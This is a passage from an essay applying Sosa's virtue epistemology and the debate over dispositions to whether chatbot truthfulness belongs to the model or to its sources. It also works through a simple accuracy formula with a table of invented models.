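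### Skill, shape and situation

Another philosopher, Ernest Sosa, includes the surroundings in his account of competence. He calls a success "apt" if it comes from the competence of whoever achieved it rather than from luck. *Mind-World Relations* (2015) applies this idea to perception and intentional action as well as knowledge. A complete competence has three parts: skill, shape and situation. *Epistemic Explanations*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, illustrates them with a driver, who needs to know how to drive, to be awake and sober, and to have a sound road and good weather.

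A chatbot's skill would be what it has learned to do, such as comparing documents. Its shape might include whether its search tool is working and its operator's instructions. Its situation would include the state of the agencies and newsrooms it relies on. On this account, a chatbot can lose its complete competence on vaccines because the CDC rewrites a page, even though its skill hasn't changed.

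Poor conditions don't excuse every failure, because a competent person sometimes declines to act. Sosa makes this point in an interview with Marshall (2016), in *The Virtue Epistemologists*, using the example of a hunter called Diana. She needs to choose her shots well, which means holding her fire if the target is too far away or the light is poor. Sosa treats suspending judgment in the same way, so a person should answer a question only if the answer would be apt. But a chatbot that answered only the easiest questions would be reliable and unimpressive, like an archer who shot only at targets a foot away.

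The model's competence therefore includes judging the situation. This supports the weak claim, because both the state of the sources and the model's ability to notice it matter.

### Fragile glasses and changed locks

The main objection to moving truthfulness out of the model is that it could be a property of the model even if it shows only under the right conditions, just as a glass is fragile even though it breaks only if something hits it. Gómez Alonso (2021), in *Robust Virtue Epistemology and the Ontology of Complete Competences*, argues that a glass wrapped in styrofoam still has the power to break. He thinks people's competences likewise depend only on the people who have them, while the surroundings affect whether people can show those competences.

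Not all philosophers agree that an object's powers depend only on the object itself. One of Jennifer McKitrick's counterexamples is a key's power to open a particular door. If someone changes the lock, the key loses that power even though its metal stays the same. Gómez Alonso replies that her argument relies on a questionable view of what counts as a property.

The dispute matters less once we separate two meanings of "truthfulness". One is a model's record, the true and false answers it actually gives. Like the breaking of a glass, this record depends on the surroundings, so the third premise applies to it. The other is a tendency to give true answers when the sources have a certain quality. This tendency is like the glass's fragility, and a decline in the sources' quality doesn't show that it has changed.

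Some truthful tendencies work only with a particular source. A model that answers vaccine questions accurately because it always follows the CDC will start getting them wrong if the CDC becomes unreliable. If it instead compared the CDC's claims with published studies, it would have an ability it could use in more situations.

If truthfulness means saying what is true, it depends on the record, so it belongs to the model and its sources together. The tendency to be truthful can belong largely to the model, and so can honesty, which MASK scores without an answer key. Schuster and colleagues studied one such tendency, abstaining, by giving different models the same conflicting tables, and found large differences in how readily the models abstained.

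### How exposed a model is to its sources

A simple formula shows how a model's tendencies and the quality of its sources combine:

accuracy = s × f + (1 − s) × r

The sources are right on a share s of questions. The model is right with frequency f on those questions and r on the rest. If f is 90% and r is 10%, the model's overall accuracy falls from 86% to 66% when s falls from 95% to 70%. If r is 50%, accuracy falls only from 88% to 78%.

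| Invented model | f | r | Accuracy if s = 95% | Accuracy if s = 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies its sources perfectly | 100% | 0% | 95% | 70% |
| Mostly copies its sources | 90% | 10% | 86% | 66% |
| Corrects half of its sources' errors | 90% | 50% | 88% | 78% |

For every percentage point that s falls, accuracy falls by f − r points, so a model that copies its sources more faithfully loses more accuracy as they get worse. A perfect copier loses a full point, which is how the strong claim describes all models. But the perfect copier is also the most accurate of the three when the sources are good, and it beats the model that corrects errors as long as the sources are right on more than about 83% of questions. A developer who trusts the institutions therefore has a good reason to train a model to copy them, even though that model will lose the most accuracy if they fail.

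The formula also implies that nobody can say what percentage of truthfulness belongs to the model, because the model's ability to catch errors adds more accuracy when its sources contain more errors. Raising r from 10% to 50% adds 2 points to accuracy when the sources are right 95% of the time, but 12 points when they are right 70% of the time.

The value of f is fairly easy to estimate. In Stanford's test on same-day BBC stories, f was about 95% for the best chatbots on simple news questions, assuming the BBC had its facts right. Much less is known about r. Five of 11 chatbots didn't repeat the false story about Chinese planes flying to Iran, so r was at most 45% on that question, and it could be lower because some of the five may have declined to answer. A proper estimate of r would need many questions on which the leading source is known to be wrong, such as Argentina's inflation in 2010,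 and an answer key based on better evidence.

The formula doesn't cover questions that no source answers, or models that decline to guess. It treats sources as either right or wrong, although they often disagree. It also treats s as independent of the model, but chatbots may lower s if they take readers away from newsrooms or spread invented figures that other people then publish.

The most serious omission is that r can fall along with s. A model usually catches one source's error by consulting an independent one. Suppose the independent sources decline too, and r falls from 50% to 20% while s falls from 95% to 70%. The accuracy of the model that corrects errors then drops from 88% to 69%, almost as much as that of the model that mostly copies. It would still be as good at comparing sources, but would have fewer independent ones to compare.
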